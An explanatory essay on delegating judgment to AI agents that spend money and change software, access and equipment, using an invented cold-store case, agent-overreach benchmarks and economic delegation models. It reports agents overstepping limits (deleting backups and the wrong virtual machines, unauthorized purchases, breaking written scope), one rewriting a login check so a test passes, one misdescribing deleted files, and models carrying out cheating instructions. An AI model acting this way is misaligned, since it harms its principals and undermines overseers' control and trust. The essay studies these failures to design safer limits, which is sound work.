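# Delegating judgment to AI agents that act on money, software, contracts, access rights and equipment

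## What changes when an AI agent acts instead of answering

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The agent pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools that can change things outside it. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call on, for example to search the web, send an email or transfer money. Without tools, the same model is a chatbot. It can draft the email or recommend a purchase, but someone else has to send the email or make the purchase.

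Consumers already use agents that spend money. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and on 2 December 2026 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, does similar work. People in the United States and Canada set up more than 10 million Muse agents in about six weeks, according to Meta's chief executive (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

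An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. The developer builds the model or the agent product. The deployer connects that product to its own systems and puts it to work. A company that deploys an agent for its own purposes is also its principal.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out the mechanism for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. Stripped of detail it runs like this:

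1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the surroundings (such as the folder the agent is working in) and the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, for instance a command to list the files in a folder.
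3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model processes the longer prompt and chooses again. The loop ends when it produces a message and no further tool call.

The model only produces text, and the harness changes things in the world by executing some of it. A deployer can put a check between the request for a tool call and its execution, but the bare loop has none. No one writes out the sequence of steps beforehand, since each choice depends on what the last tool returned. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which is the span between a user's message and the reply. When the accumulated record grows too long for the model to process at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so late in a long task the agent is working from a condensed account of the early part.

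Bolin points out that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. The agent's closing message ("I added the file you asked for") returns control to the user after the file has been created.

An agent can start a turn without a person typing anything. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office jobs, can run a task on a schedule or in response to an event, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Dots go further. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working while the user is away, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

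### What the tools are for

The best available measurement of how much of this activity changes something, and how much only looks things up, comes from Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* compares to a universal plug. An MCP server is a small program that gives any compatible agent access to a capability, such as a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet.

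Stein had a language model sort every tool into one of three classes. Perception tools read data by querying a database, searching the internet or taking a measurement. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and planning aids, work on data the agent already has. Action tools change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. To test the sorting, fourteen human experts each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

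Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. (The starting figure is 27% in the paper but 24% in the Institute's own summary.) Among tools from registered companies, the share rose more steeply, from 21% to 71%. Yet action tools make up just 36% of published tools, and about half only read information. The gap arises because downloads are concentrated in a few popular packages, especially those that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of their downloads involved some capacity to act. A tool that sends one kind of cryptocurrency has fairly predictable effects, but a browser tool lets an agent do most of what a person can do in a browser. A deployer who reads the list of an agent's tools may therefore learn little about what the agent could do with them.

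These percentages are based on downloads, which record that somebody installed a package. Stein had no count of how often agents then called the tools inside it, and had download data for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the study. The calculation also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a package with many action tools raises the action share even if its owner only uses it to read. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day. The action class includes logging in to a website and running code in a sealed test environment, neither of which necessarily changes anything the principal cares about. The direction of the shift is probably right, but the 65% is a share of installations and doesn't measure the share of agent steps that alter the world.

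Software development and other IT tasks account for 67% of published tools and 90% of downloads. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also found a concentration in software work. Finance, business management and customer service together supply 18% of the tools and about 5% of server downloads, but the number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most experience with agents that act therefore comes from programming, and it is a weaker guide to payments or machinery because a programming team can often restore an earlier version of a file.

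### A cold store as a worked example

In an invented example, a food distributor instructs an agent to "keep the cold store stocked and within temperature this week". The agent pays suppliers, places orders, edits the software that triggers reorders, gives couriers access to the building and adjusts the refrigeration. It takes about 200 actions a week, a little more than one an hour, day and night. By comparison, in a survey of deployers that Stein cites, 68% typically allowed their agents no more than ten steps before a person stepped in.

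The agent has a purchasing budget of $60,000, but it also controls the refrigeration for a room holding $500,000 of stock. A bad refrigeration setting requires no spending and could spoil goods worth more than eight times the budget, so the budget is a poor guide to the largest possible loss.

Suppose the store is running low on frozen cod. The usual order is 40 cases at $100 each, or $4,000. The supplier has just changed its order form to count in crates of twelve cases, and the language model overlooks the change. Its answer is 40 crates, which is 480 cases and costs $48,000.

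An AI system that only answers produces informational outputs, which are texts, figures or recommendations that have no effect until a person or another system acts on them. For example, a distributor's purchasing clerk asks how much cod to order, and the system recommends 40 crates from the usual supplier for $48,000. The clerk may notice that the total is twelve times the usual one. If not, the clerk still has to fill in the supplier's form, where the total appears again, and later somebody in accounts has to release the payment. Nobody designed these steps as safety checks; they exist because people still do the work of ordering. A hurried clerk can copy the number without checking it. If the distributor's reordering software takes the figure from a shared file and places the order itself, the checks disappear, so whether an output is merely informational depends on what is connected to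 it.

When the agent does the job itself, its first tool call reads the stock level, its second reads the supplier's form, and its third submits the order. Submitting the order is a direct action, a step by the agent that itself changes money, software, data, contracts, access rights or equipment. The supplier's system returns a confirmation number, which goes into the prompt. This looks like success, because an order for the wrong quantity gets the same confirmation as an order for the right one, so the agent pays the invoice. A delivery of this size needs a second van, so the agent issues another courier an entry code for the evening. A large load will warm the room, so the agent sets the refrigeration colder in advance. It also saves 40 crates as the standing quantity for cod in the reordering software, so later orders will repeat the mistake. Then it accurately reports that the cod is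 on order and the store is within temperature.

One wrong number has now spread through five systems, and the distributor's staff have seen none of it. They could have stopped it at the third call if the deployer had built an approval step between the model's request and the harness's execution, so that the agent had to wait for a person to agree before continuing. Someone at the supplier might also have phoned about the odd quantity. After the final message, the staff can only undo the agent's actions, which differ in reversibility, meaning how far, how fast and at what cost anyone can undo them. Cancelling the entry code takes a moment. The order may be cancellable until the van is loaded, and getting the money back depends on the supplier.

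Requiring approval for each of the 200 weekly actions would restore the old checks, but it would also return much of the work to the staff. Economic models of delegation study this tradeoff between keeping control and gaining the agent's effort and information. The practical task is to decide which of the lost checks are worth restoring.

### Authority and access

An agent's authority and its access both limit what it does. Its authority is what the principal has permitted it to do. Its access is what its credentials let it do, whether permitted or not. A credential is a password, key or token that a computer system accepts as proof of the right to act. The distributor may tell its agent to pay only existing suppliers, but if the agent holds the company's ordinary bank login, it can pay anyone. Likewise, the password for the refrigeration controller probably lets the agent set any temperature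 the machine can reach, including ones that would ruin the stock.

Codex limits its agent through both written instructions and technical restrictions. Its prompt includes a message stating which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user before running a command, which the model may or may not follow. Codex also has a sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach, but it covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Bolin explains that tools from elsewhere, including those on MCP servers, fall outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. A deployer who has read the permissions message and switched on the sandbox could easily think the agent has less access than it does.

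An agent also tends to have more than one way to reach the same resource. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if it has the user's login, or by running code if it has the right token. Removing the Drive tool blocks only the first of these routes.

When an agent's access is wider than its authority, only the model's adherence to its instructions keeps it within that authority. OpenAI trained Operator, an earlier agent that used a web browser, to ask the user before any significant step. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* gives submitting an order and sending an email as examples. AARP, the American organisation for older people, recounts how a newspaper columnist's Operator "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs. One order can't show how often such training fails, but it shows that when the training does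 fail, an agent with the means to pay can spend money without permission. The purchase is an example of overreach, which is an action outside the agent's authority taken while it pursues a legitimate task. Stein lists more serious examples, including agents that deleted live databases, and attributes the damage to their having tools for irreversible actions.

A limit set outside the model, such as a credit limit at a payment company, holds regardless of what text the model produces, until somebody changes it. In Muse's first week, Meta had the payment company Stripe raise credit limits because people were buying more than expected, according to Osmonbekov. A mandate is a recorded limit on the agent's authority that a system can check before the agent acts, such as a payee, an amount or an expiry date. The distributor can use a mandate to narrow the agent's access towards what it is authorized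 to do, for instance by having the bank refuse any payee who is not on the supplier list.

None of this would have prevented the cod order. The supplier was on the list, $48,000 was within the $60,000 budget, and the distributor had told the agent to keep the store stocked without saying how much cod was enough. The agent stayed within its authority and its access. It erred in its discretion, the choices left to it between the principal's instruction and the final action.

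## Finding the decisions an instruction leaves open

"Keep the cold store stocked and within temperature this week" sounds like a complete instruction, because anyone who has worked at the distributor for a month knows roughly how much cod to buy. The agent doesn't know unless someone has written it down. Before handing over the task, the distributor needs a list of the choices its instruction leaves to the agent. Six questions find most of them:

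1. What result does the principal want?
2. Which object does the instruction refer to (which supplier, account, file or machine)?
3. By what means may the agent reach the result?
4. How far may it go, in money, quantity, time or number of things affected?
5. What should it do when something blocks it?
6. When should it stop?

These questions work best when asked separately for each system the agent can change, such as orders, payments, the reordering software, entry codes and the refrigeration at the cold store. For each question, the person making the list tries to write down two answers that both fit the words of the instruction but lead to different actions. The agent can keep the choice if the principal would be happy with either answer, but if the principal would object to one, the decision is open and someone should settle it with a sentence in the instruction or a mandate. A colleague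 who didn't write the instruction will usually find more open decisions than its author, who already has one reading in mind.

Five systems and six questions make thirty entries, many of them trivial. These are the ones that matter most for the cold store:

| Question | What the instruction leaves open | A reading the distributor would reject | How the distributor settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What result? | How much stock counts as "stocked" | Fill every shelf, even with fish that will expire unsold | Ten days' average sales of each product |
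| Which object? | Whether "40" means cases or crates | Order 40 crates | Count in cases and convert before ordering |
| By what means? | Whether to place single orders or change the reordering software | Save a new standing quantity | Single orders only; entry codes expire after one delivery |
| How far? | The size of an order and the range of temperatures | Buy a year's cod at a discount | At most twice the usual quantity; between −22 °C and −18 °C |
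| When blocked? | What to do if a supplier has no cod or the bank refuses a payment | Split one payment into two smaller ones | Try the other listed suppliers, then ask the purchasing clerk |
| When to stop? | What to do if two thermometers disagree | Keep adjusting the refrigeration | Hold −20 °C and phone the engineer |

Two of these entries would have caught the cod order. The rule about counting in cases addresses the mistake directly, but only someone who expected a supplier to change its units would think of writing it. The limit of twice the usual quantity would have stopped an order of 480 cases, whatever the cause. Limits on how far the agent may go are useful because they work against mistakes that nobody foresaw.

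The questions about being blocked and about stopping are easy to forget, since whoever writes an instruction usually has the normal case in mind. Agents also handle these situations badly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other contained a single flaw that should have made the agent refuse or ask. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Averaged over all models, the score was highest when the agent lacked a necessary tool (67%) and lowest when two sources of information contradicted each other (28%). The cod order is a case of contradictory sources, because the distributor's records counted cases and the supplier's form counted crates. When the flaw appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned evidence of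 it.

Seven of the models cancelled a passenger's flight before flagging that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An instruction can guard against this by requiring the agent to check, before any irreversible step, that the step after it is possible. Telling the agent to wait whenever it is unsure is not enough, because waiting is fairly harmless for a payment but could spoil the stock in a warming cold store. Instructions for the refrigeration therefore also need a fallback setting and a phone number to call.

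### How agents fill the gaps

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do when an instruction is harmless but incomplete. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. It has 69 task families, such as deleting old branches of a code project, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

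The instruction for each task varies along three dimensions. Intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to a request with little context. Target also has four, from a unique name to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects. Possible damage has two levels, with the wording describing the same operation as taking place either in a contained setting or on a shared or live system. Combining these levels gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. Only the wording changes between versions of a task, while the files, tools and correct action stay the same.

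The agents worked in sealed containers and could act without asking for confirmation. After each run, a program compared the system's state with its state before the run. A run counted as a safe success if the agent did what was intended and nothing more. It counted as an overreach if the agent changed the wrong object or used a broader or more destructive operation than the task needed.

Agents overreached in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. When runs in which they asked a question or did nothing are also counted, the share falls to 27.0–46.3%. Neither range shows how often agents overreach in ordinary use, because only one prompt in 32 was fully explicit. Comparisons between the versions are more useful.

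Vagueness about the target reduced safe successes the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% when the prompt named the target uniquely to 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Part of this drop follows from the design, since a guess among several candidates will usually be wrong. But the agents could have asked, and in the vaguest condition they still acted in 36.4% to 81.3% of runs, depending on the model and harness. Vague intent mattered less (safe successes fell from 50.9% to 29.4%), probably because an agent that knows which object is meant can often work out what to do with it. Even when the prompt named the target uniquely, agents overreached in about a third of the runs in which they acted.

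Greater possible damage barely changed the agents' readiness to act. They acted in 65.5% of runs in the contained setting and 64.0% on shared or live systems. This was the weakest of the three manipulations, with two levels instead of four, so a stronger warning might have had more effect. Still, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with different models and tasks. Agents correctly held back in 58.5% of the flawed tasks that asked them to change something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. A deployer shouldn't expect an agent to hold back just because an action is serious.

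Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not when the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues think this is because a missing target raises an obvious question ("which of these three?"), while danger doesn't indicate that any particular fact is missing. How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. OpenAI's model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex and in 10.5% inside OpenCode, another coding harness. Training can also raise the rate. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84% of cases overall.

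### Single objects and shared controls

The kind of thing the agent was changing made a large difference. On tasks that altered one bounded object, such as a branch, a stored file or a ticket, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the category. The rate was 59.8% for tasks that controlled deployments and network traffic, and 77.2% for those that controlled infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. (Ji and colleagues treat the last figure as a trend and not a precise estimate, because the category has few tasks.)

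They attribute the difference to shared control systems. Deleting the wrong branch damages that branch, but a traffic rule, alert setting or storage quota governs many things at once. An agent can therefore start from the right object and still change the behaviour of everything else under the same control. For example, an agent asked to silence one noisy alert may find a setting that silences that alert and the rest of its group.

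The cold store has both kinds. An order for cod is a bounded object, and if it goes wrong the distributor has too much cod. The temperature setting is a shared control, because if the agent lowers it for one delivery, every product in the room gets colder. The reordering software could be either, depending on whether the agent edits the quantity for cod or the formula for all frozen goods. So the list should also include what else depends on each object.

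The five combinations Ji and colleagues tested used three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. The exact rates will not carry over to stronger models, but the distinction between single objects and shared controls probably will, since it comes from how the systems are built.

### Putting the limits in writing

An obvious remedy is to state the limits. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without them, using newer models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The study removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the limits in 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in total. With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0% of tasks and complied with the limits in 98.7% of runs. Without the goal, they finished only 13.8%, which a principal would notice. Without the limits, they still finished 77.5% but complied in only 4.7% of runs, and every run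 that finished the task broke at least one limit.

The agents could not have known about all of these limits, and the testers had deliberately placed forbidden tools within reach, so the 4.7% doesn't measure disobedience. The worry is that users can't tell from the result that a limit was missing. The agents also didn't ask about missing limits often enough to help much. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering every question the agents raised would have lifted compliance only to 9.4%. They advise users to state the permitted operations and data access first, then the required result, then the inputs. The same pattern appears when agents read data rather than change it. The seven models in *OverAct* (2026) opened more information than the request needed, and this increased sharply as requests became less specific.

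*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a statement of scope is removed and everything else stays the same. Its scenarios are ordinary requests that an agent can complete without touching anything off limits. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and a backup containing the only copy of some live passwords. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four products in the example deleted the backup.

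In 76 paired scenarios, only one version of each prompt included a paragraph headed "Scope of consent". Removing the paragraph raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1% when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on the Chinese model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% when it ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

These scenarios were a small, hand-picked set. In the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the prompt, the files and the traps, the same combination of Claude Code and GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of runs with no statement of scope and 11.8% with an explicit one. A gap that small could easily be chance. The choice of product had a far larger effect. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but 1.1% inside OpenHands, a product that tends to ask before continuing. A written scope helps, sometimes a great deal, but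 a deployer can't assume it will produce the drop from 17.1% to zero seen in the smaller set.

Qu and colleagues compared how agents behaved with and without a statement of scope. Without one, the agents often failed to work out the same boundary from the task itself. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent given the statement stops inferring boundaries and only matches its actions against the text. Their comparison can't establish this, because an agent that fully understood the statement would also behave better with it. One of the published records is harder to reconcile with understanding. Although the prompt explicitly stated what was out of scope and the folder contained a file marked "do not delete", OpenHands running GLM-4.6 deleted that file and a database script needed for legal compliance, and described the folder as temporary leftovers.

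If agents do match text, a prohibition may cover little beyond the actions it names. In another record, a user asked Claude Code to make a failing test of an administrator page pass. One way to cheat was to delete the page's login check. The agent kept the check but rewrote it to let everyone through. A rule against deleting the check would not have helped, but a rule that the page must still refuse strangers would have. Likewise, "pay only listed suppliers" doesn't stop the cold store agent from paying a listed supplier six months in advance. A limit is safer when written as a condition that must still hold after the agent acts than as a list of forbidden actions.

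Agents may also break a limit that keeps them from reaching their goal. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks whose goals could be reached only by breaking the written scope. Depending on the model, they stayed within scope 34.4% to 86.7% of the time. Telling an agent to achieve a result without telling it that failure is acceptable creates the same conflict. If the distributor would rather have an empty shelf than pay an unknown supplier, it should tell its agent so.

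Developers' own tests of stronger models give mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, although the absolute rates were low. The company Hyrax (2026) quotes the card's explanation that the model reads instructions too permissively, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". In one of the card's examples, a user asked the Sol version to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model didn't find them where it looked, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7. The user had named the exact targets but had not said what to do if they were missing.

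OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test built around difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and the next model, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the newer model took significantly fewer destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions and data loss, in simulated workplaces. But Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware of crossing a line.

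Better models should therefore keep to stated limits more reliably and make more sensible guesses about unstated ones. But they can't know a limit that exists only in the purchasing clerk's head, and in the cold store example, most of the limits in the table are of this kind.

### When the principal benefits from vagueness

The gaps so far have been accidental, but a principal may also leave a decision open because it is convenient not to make it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a standard test of honesty. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so an honest person would make about 35 cents and someone who always reported a six would make 60.

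In the first study, 597 people were randomly assigned to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for which number the machine should report for each roll. Others chose one of three sets of training examples, which were honest, were partly dishonest or always reported a six. A third group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were nearly the same.

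| How the person reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| Through an explicit rule | about 75% |
| Through training examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of lying. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to confront the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine and claim not to have known what it would do.

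The finding doesn't transfer directly to agents that take written instructions. In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain language, and only about 25% asked for dishonest reports, much the same as with explicit rules. They also asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. The stakes were a few cents, and the dial openly offered a choice between profit and accuracy, whereas people have plenty of honest reasons to set a goal such as "keep the store stocked". The risk is greatest when an instruction resembles the dial, as "cut our supplier costs by 10%" would. An agent could meet that target by falsely reporting deliveries as short and claiming refunds, even if no one at the distributor had asked it to.

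A human clerk might refuse to do that. In the die-roll and tax-reporting experiments, human agents carried out about 25–40% of instructions for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out roughly 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. Those models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, so the gap may be smaller today. General reminders about fairness reduced the models' compliance, but it fell most when the experimenters added an explicit ban on the specific act to the end of the principal's instruction.

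The list of open decisions can have a similar effect on the principal. To write down how the agent may reduce supplier costs, someone has to explicitly approve or reject false refund claims. An auditor can also look for decisions that were left open even though the organisation stood to gain from a harmful interpretation of the instruction.

### How much to settle in advance

For every decision the distributor settles, someone has to write the rule, keep it current and deal with the cases it handles badly. If the region runs out of cod, an agent that may order only cod will leave a gap on the shelf, while one that may substitute haddock will keep customers supplied. An instruction that covered every case would amount to an ordinary reordering program, which the distributor could have bought without a language model.

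The evidence is mixed on how much restraint reduces task completion. In UnderSpecBench, OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 had both the highest rate of safe success (36.8% of all runs) and the highest rate of overreach (46.3%), largely because it acted in 83% of runs. When it did act, it overreached about as often as most of the agent and model combinations that acted less. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off between their two best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the sound tasks and correctly held back on 65.4% of the flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 managed 76.5% and 79.0%. But in Qu and colleagues' main benchmark, OpenHands went out of scope least and still completed 74.8% of tasks, against 69.9% for Claude Code. Restraint seems to reduce task completion substantially when it means not acting, but fairly little when it means doing the task and leaving everything else alone.

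That suggests being strict about targets and limits and relaxed about means, except where the means run through a shared control. A revised instruction for the cold store might read:

> Until Sunday night, keep ten days' stock of each product in the cold store. Buy only from listed suppliers, and order no more than twice the usual number of cases at a time. Keep the room between −22 °C and −18 °C. Do not change the reordering software. An empty shelf is acceptable. If two records disagree about an order, ask the purchasing clerk before placing it. If the thermometers disagree, hold −20 °C and phone the engineer.

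The agent still chooses the supplier, the day and the delivery slot, and may split an order between vans. It could also ignore any of these instructions, so the distributor would want the ordering system to reject oversized orders and the refrigeration controller to reject settings outside the permitted range.

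## Estimating how added discretion changes the risk

The revised instruction leaves the cold store's agent some discretion, which could make the store run better or worse. Since the 1970s, economists have studied whether to set a fixed rule or let a well-informed subordinate decide, mostly with company managers in mind. Their simplest model gives a usable first estimate of the effect.

### A fixed rule against an informed agent

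Suppose the right weekly order of frozen peas averages 60 cases but varies with holidays, weather and customers' plans. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 30 cases. The distributor can order 60 cases every week or let the agent choose each order based on the circumstances. In the model, the penalty for a wrong order is proportional to the square of the error, so missing by 20 cases is four times as bad as missing by 10.

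We write θ for the right quantity each week and σ² for its variance (the square of the standard deviation). An order fixed at the average misses by the difference between that week's θ and the average, so its expected loss is σ², or 30² = 900.

The agent orders θ + b + ε, where b is its bias, a constant tendency to order too much or too little, and ε is a random error with mean zero and variance s². Its expected loss is the average of (b + ε)², which equals b² + s² because the cross term averages zero. If b is 5 cases and s is 10, the expected loss is 25 + 100 = 125.

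The distributor should delegate when b² + s² is smaller than σ². Here b² + s² is 125 and σ² is 900, so it should delegate. If the random error stayed the same, the bias could grow to 28 cases before the fixed rule did better.

The estimate is weak because the error of 10 describes only ordinary weeks. If the agent confuses cases with crates of twelve, it orders 720 cases instead of 60, for a squared miss of 435,600. One such order in about 560 would cancel the agent's advantage. If the ordering system caps orders at twice the usual quantity, the same mistake produces an order of 120 cases, for a squared miss of 3,600. The agent could then make this mistake in a fifth of its orders and still beat the fixed rule.

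### Caps, advice and bias

A cap also helps against bias. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) sets out Bengt Holmström's model of this case (1977, 1984). The agent knows the right decision, while the principal knows only that it is equally likely to be any value in some range. The agent always prefers a decision higher than the right one by b. The principal can't change this preference with payments, but can restrict the decisions the agent may choose from.

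The best restriction is an upper limit, and finding it takes one line of algebra. Let the right order of peas lie anywhere from 10 to 110 cases, and call the cap k. The cap binds whenever the right order is above k − b, and in those weeks the agent orders exactly k. A single number does least harm when it equals the average of the right orders it replaces, which is halfway between k − b and 110. Setting k equal to that midpoint gives k = 110 − b. An agent with a bias of 5 should have a cap of 105 cases, and one with a bias of 30 a cap of 80. (Accounts differ on whether Holmström proved that a single unbroken range is best. Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit him with the proof, while Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, write that he only considered ranges.)

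The distributor could also ask the agent for advice and keep the decision. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares this with delegation. An agent biased toward larger orders has a reason to exaggerate, and a principal who knows this discounts its reports. As Alonso and Matouschek explain, the agent can then convey only a rough range. With a bias of 5, it can credibly report only whether the right order for peas is between 10 and 23 cases, 23 and 57, or 57 and 110.

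These are the expected squared misses when the agent knows the right quantity exactly:

| Arrangement | Bias of 5 cases | Bias of 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of 60 | 833 | 833 |
| Agent advises, distributor decides | 159 | 833 |
| Agent chooses freely | 25 | 900 |
| Agent chooses up to the best cap | 23 | 540 |

With the small bias, letting the agent choose freely is much better than asking for its advice, and adding a cap barely helps. This fits Dessein's finding that a principal should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. With the large bias, the agent's advice is worthless and letting it choose freely is worse than the fixed order, but letting it choose under a cap is still better than the fixed order.

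The advice row applies poorly to AI agents because it depends on strategic exaggeration. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of personal AI agents, assumes no intentions and treats the agent as a function that turns inputs into recommendations. If a language model suggests five cases too many regardless of what the distributor does with the figure, the distributor can subtract five. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, but that result presumably applies less to AI agents too. For AI agents, the main reason to delegate instead of asking for advice is probably that acting on advice takes staff time.

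### Who really decides

Keeping the final decision may also mean less than it seems to. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, the principal learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. A principal who knows the options picks the best one, worth B. One who doesn't will approve whatever an informed agent proposes, which yields only a fraction α of B on average. The principal's expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of finding out, is therefore

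E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose the purchasing clerk must approve every order but has time to study only one in ten, while the agent knows the options 90% of the time. The agent's proposal then determines the outcome of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the orders, even though the clerk signs them all. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, and an agent that works day and night produces both. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the argument to AI systems that advise managers. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still formally sign off.

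Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in giving up formal authority, because an employee whose boss can't overrule them has more reason to investigate. Ball and Gao extend this argument, showing that the boss can benefit from forbidding the middling choice an uninformed employee would fall back on. A language model probably doesn't need authority to motivate it, so this benefit may not exist for AI agents, but delegating to them still saves the principal's attention.

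### When nobody knows the bias

The classic models assume that the principal knows how biased the agent is. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this unrealistic for AI systems. The simple model can account for uncertainty about the bias by replacing b² with its average, m² + v, where m is the distributor's best guess of the bias and v is the variance around that guess. An agent with an expected bias of 5 cases and a standard deviation of 30 has an expected loss of 25 + 900 + 100 = 1,025, which is worse than the fixed rule's 900. The same agent might turn out to be excellent, so a cheap test that narrows the uncertainty could be worth more than a better model.

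A test for bias has to check different kinds of cases separately, because an average over all of them can hide it. An agent that orders five cases too many of one product and five too few of another has an average bias of zero but still loses 25 on each product. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, personal agents recommended higher prices to users who seemed wealthy, most strongly when the user had asked them not to. Averaging over all users would have hidden this pattern.

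Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should delegate every possible problem only to an agent with nearly the same values, but that delegating one kind of problem can make sense even if the agent is considerably misaligned. They add that an agent with more options meets different problems. For example, once the cold store's agent may pay new suppliers, it could pay fraudulent invoices that it would have ignored under the old rule. Tests run under the old rule would not include such invoices.

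If testing can't show whether an agent is trustworthy, the principal can still limit how much depends on it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that may be helpful or hostile and that advises on a risky medical treatment. The designer chooses which facts about patients the AI receives. If 25% of patients need the treatment and the AI can only distinguish one group of 1% from everyone else, even a hostile AI can cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients. Enlarging the group raises both the possible benefit and the possible harm. A distributor could similarly let a new agent choose quantities for only three of its three hundred products. Few deployers face an actively hostile agent, so this bound is cautious, but it doesn't require an estimate of the agent's bias.

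### Losses that squares describe badly

Squared loss penalizes errors equally in either direction. In a cold store, however, a room five degrees too cold wastes electricity, while one five degrees too warm may ruin the stock. When losses are unequal, bias can be useful. Suppose each missing case of peas costs $20 in lost sales and each surplus case costs $5 in storage. The best order is then well above average demand, large enough to cover demand in four weeks out of five. An agent that tends to order too much may therefore do better than an unbiased one.

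The model also averages over many weeks, which makes sense only for losses the distributor can absorb and recover. It can offset an order of too many peas by ordering fewer the next week, but it can't recover fish that has thawed. If a loss is large enough to close the business, there are no later weeks to average over.

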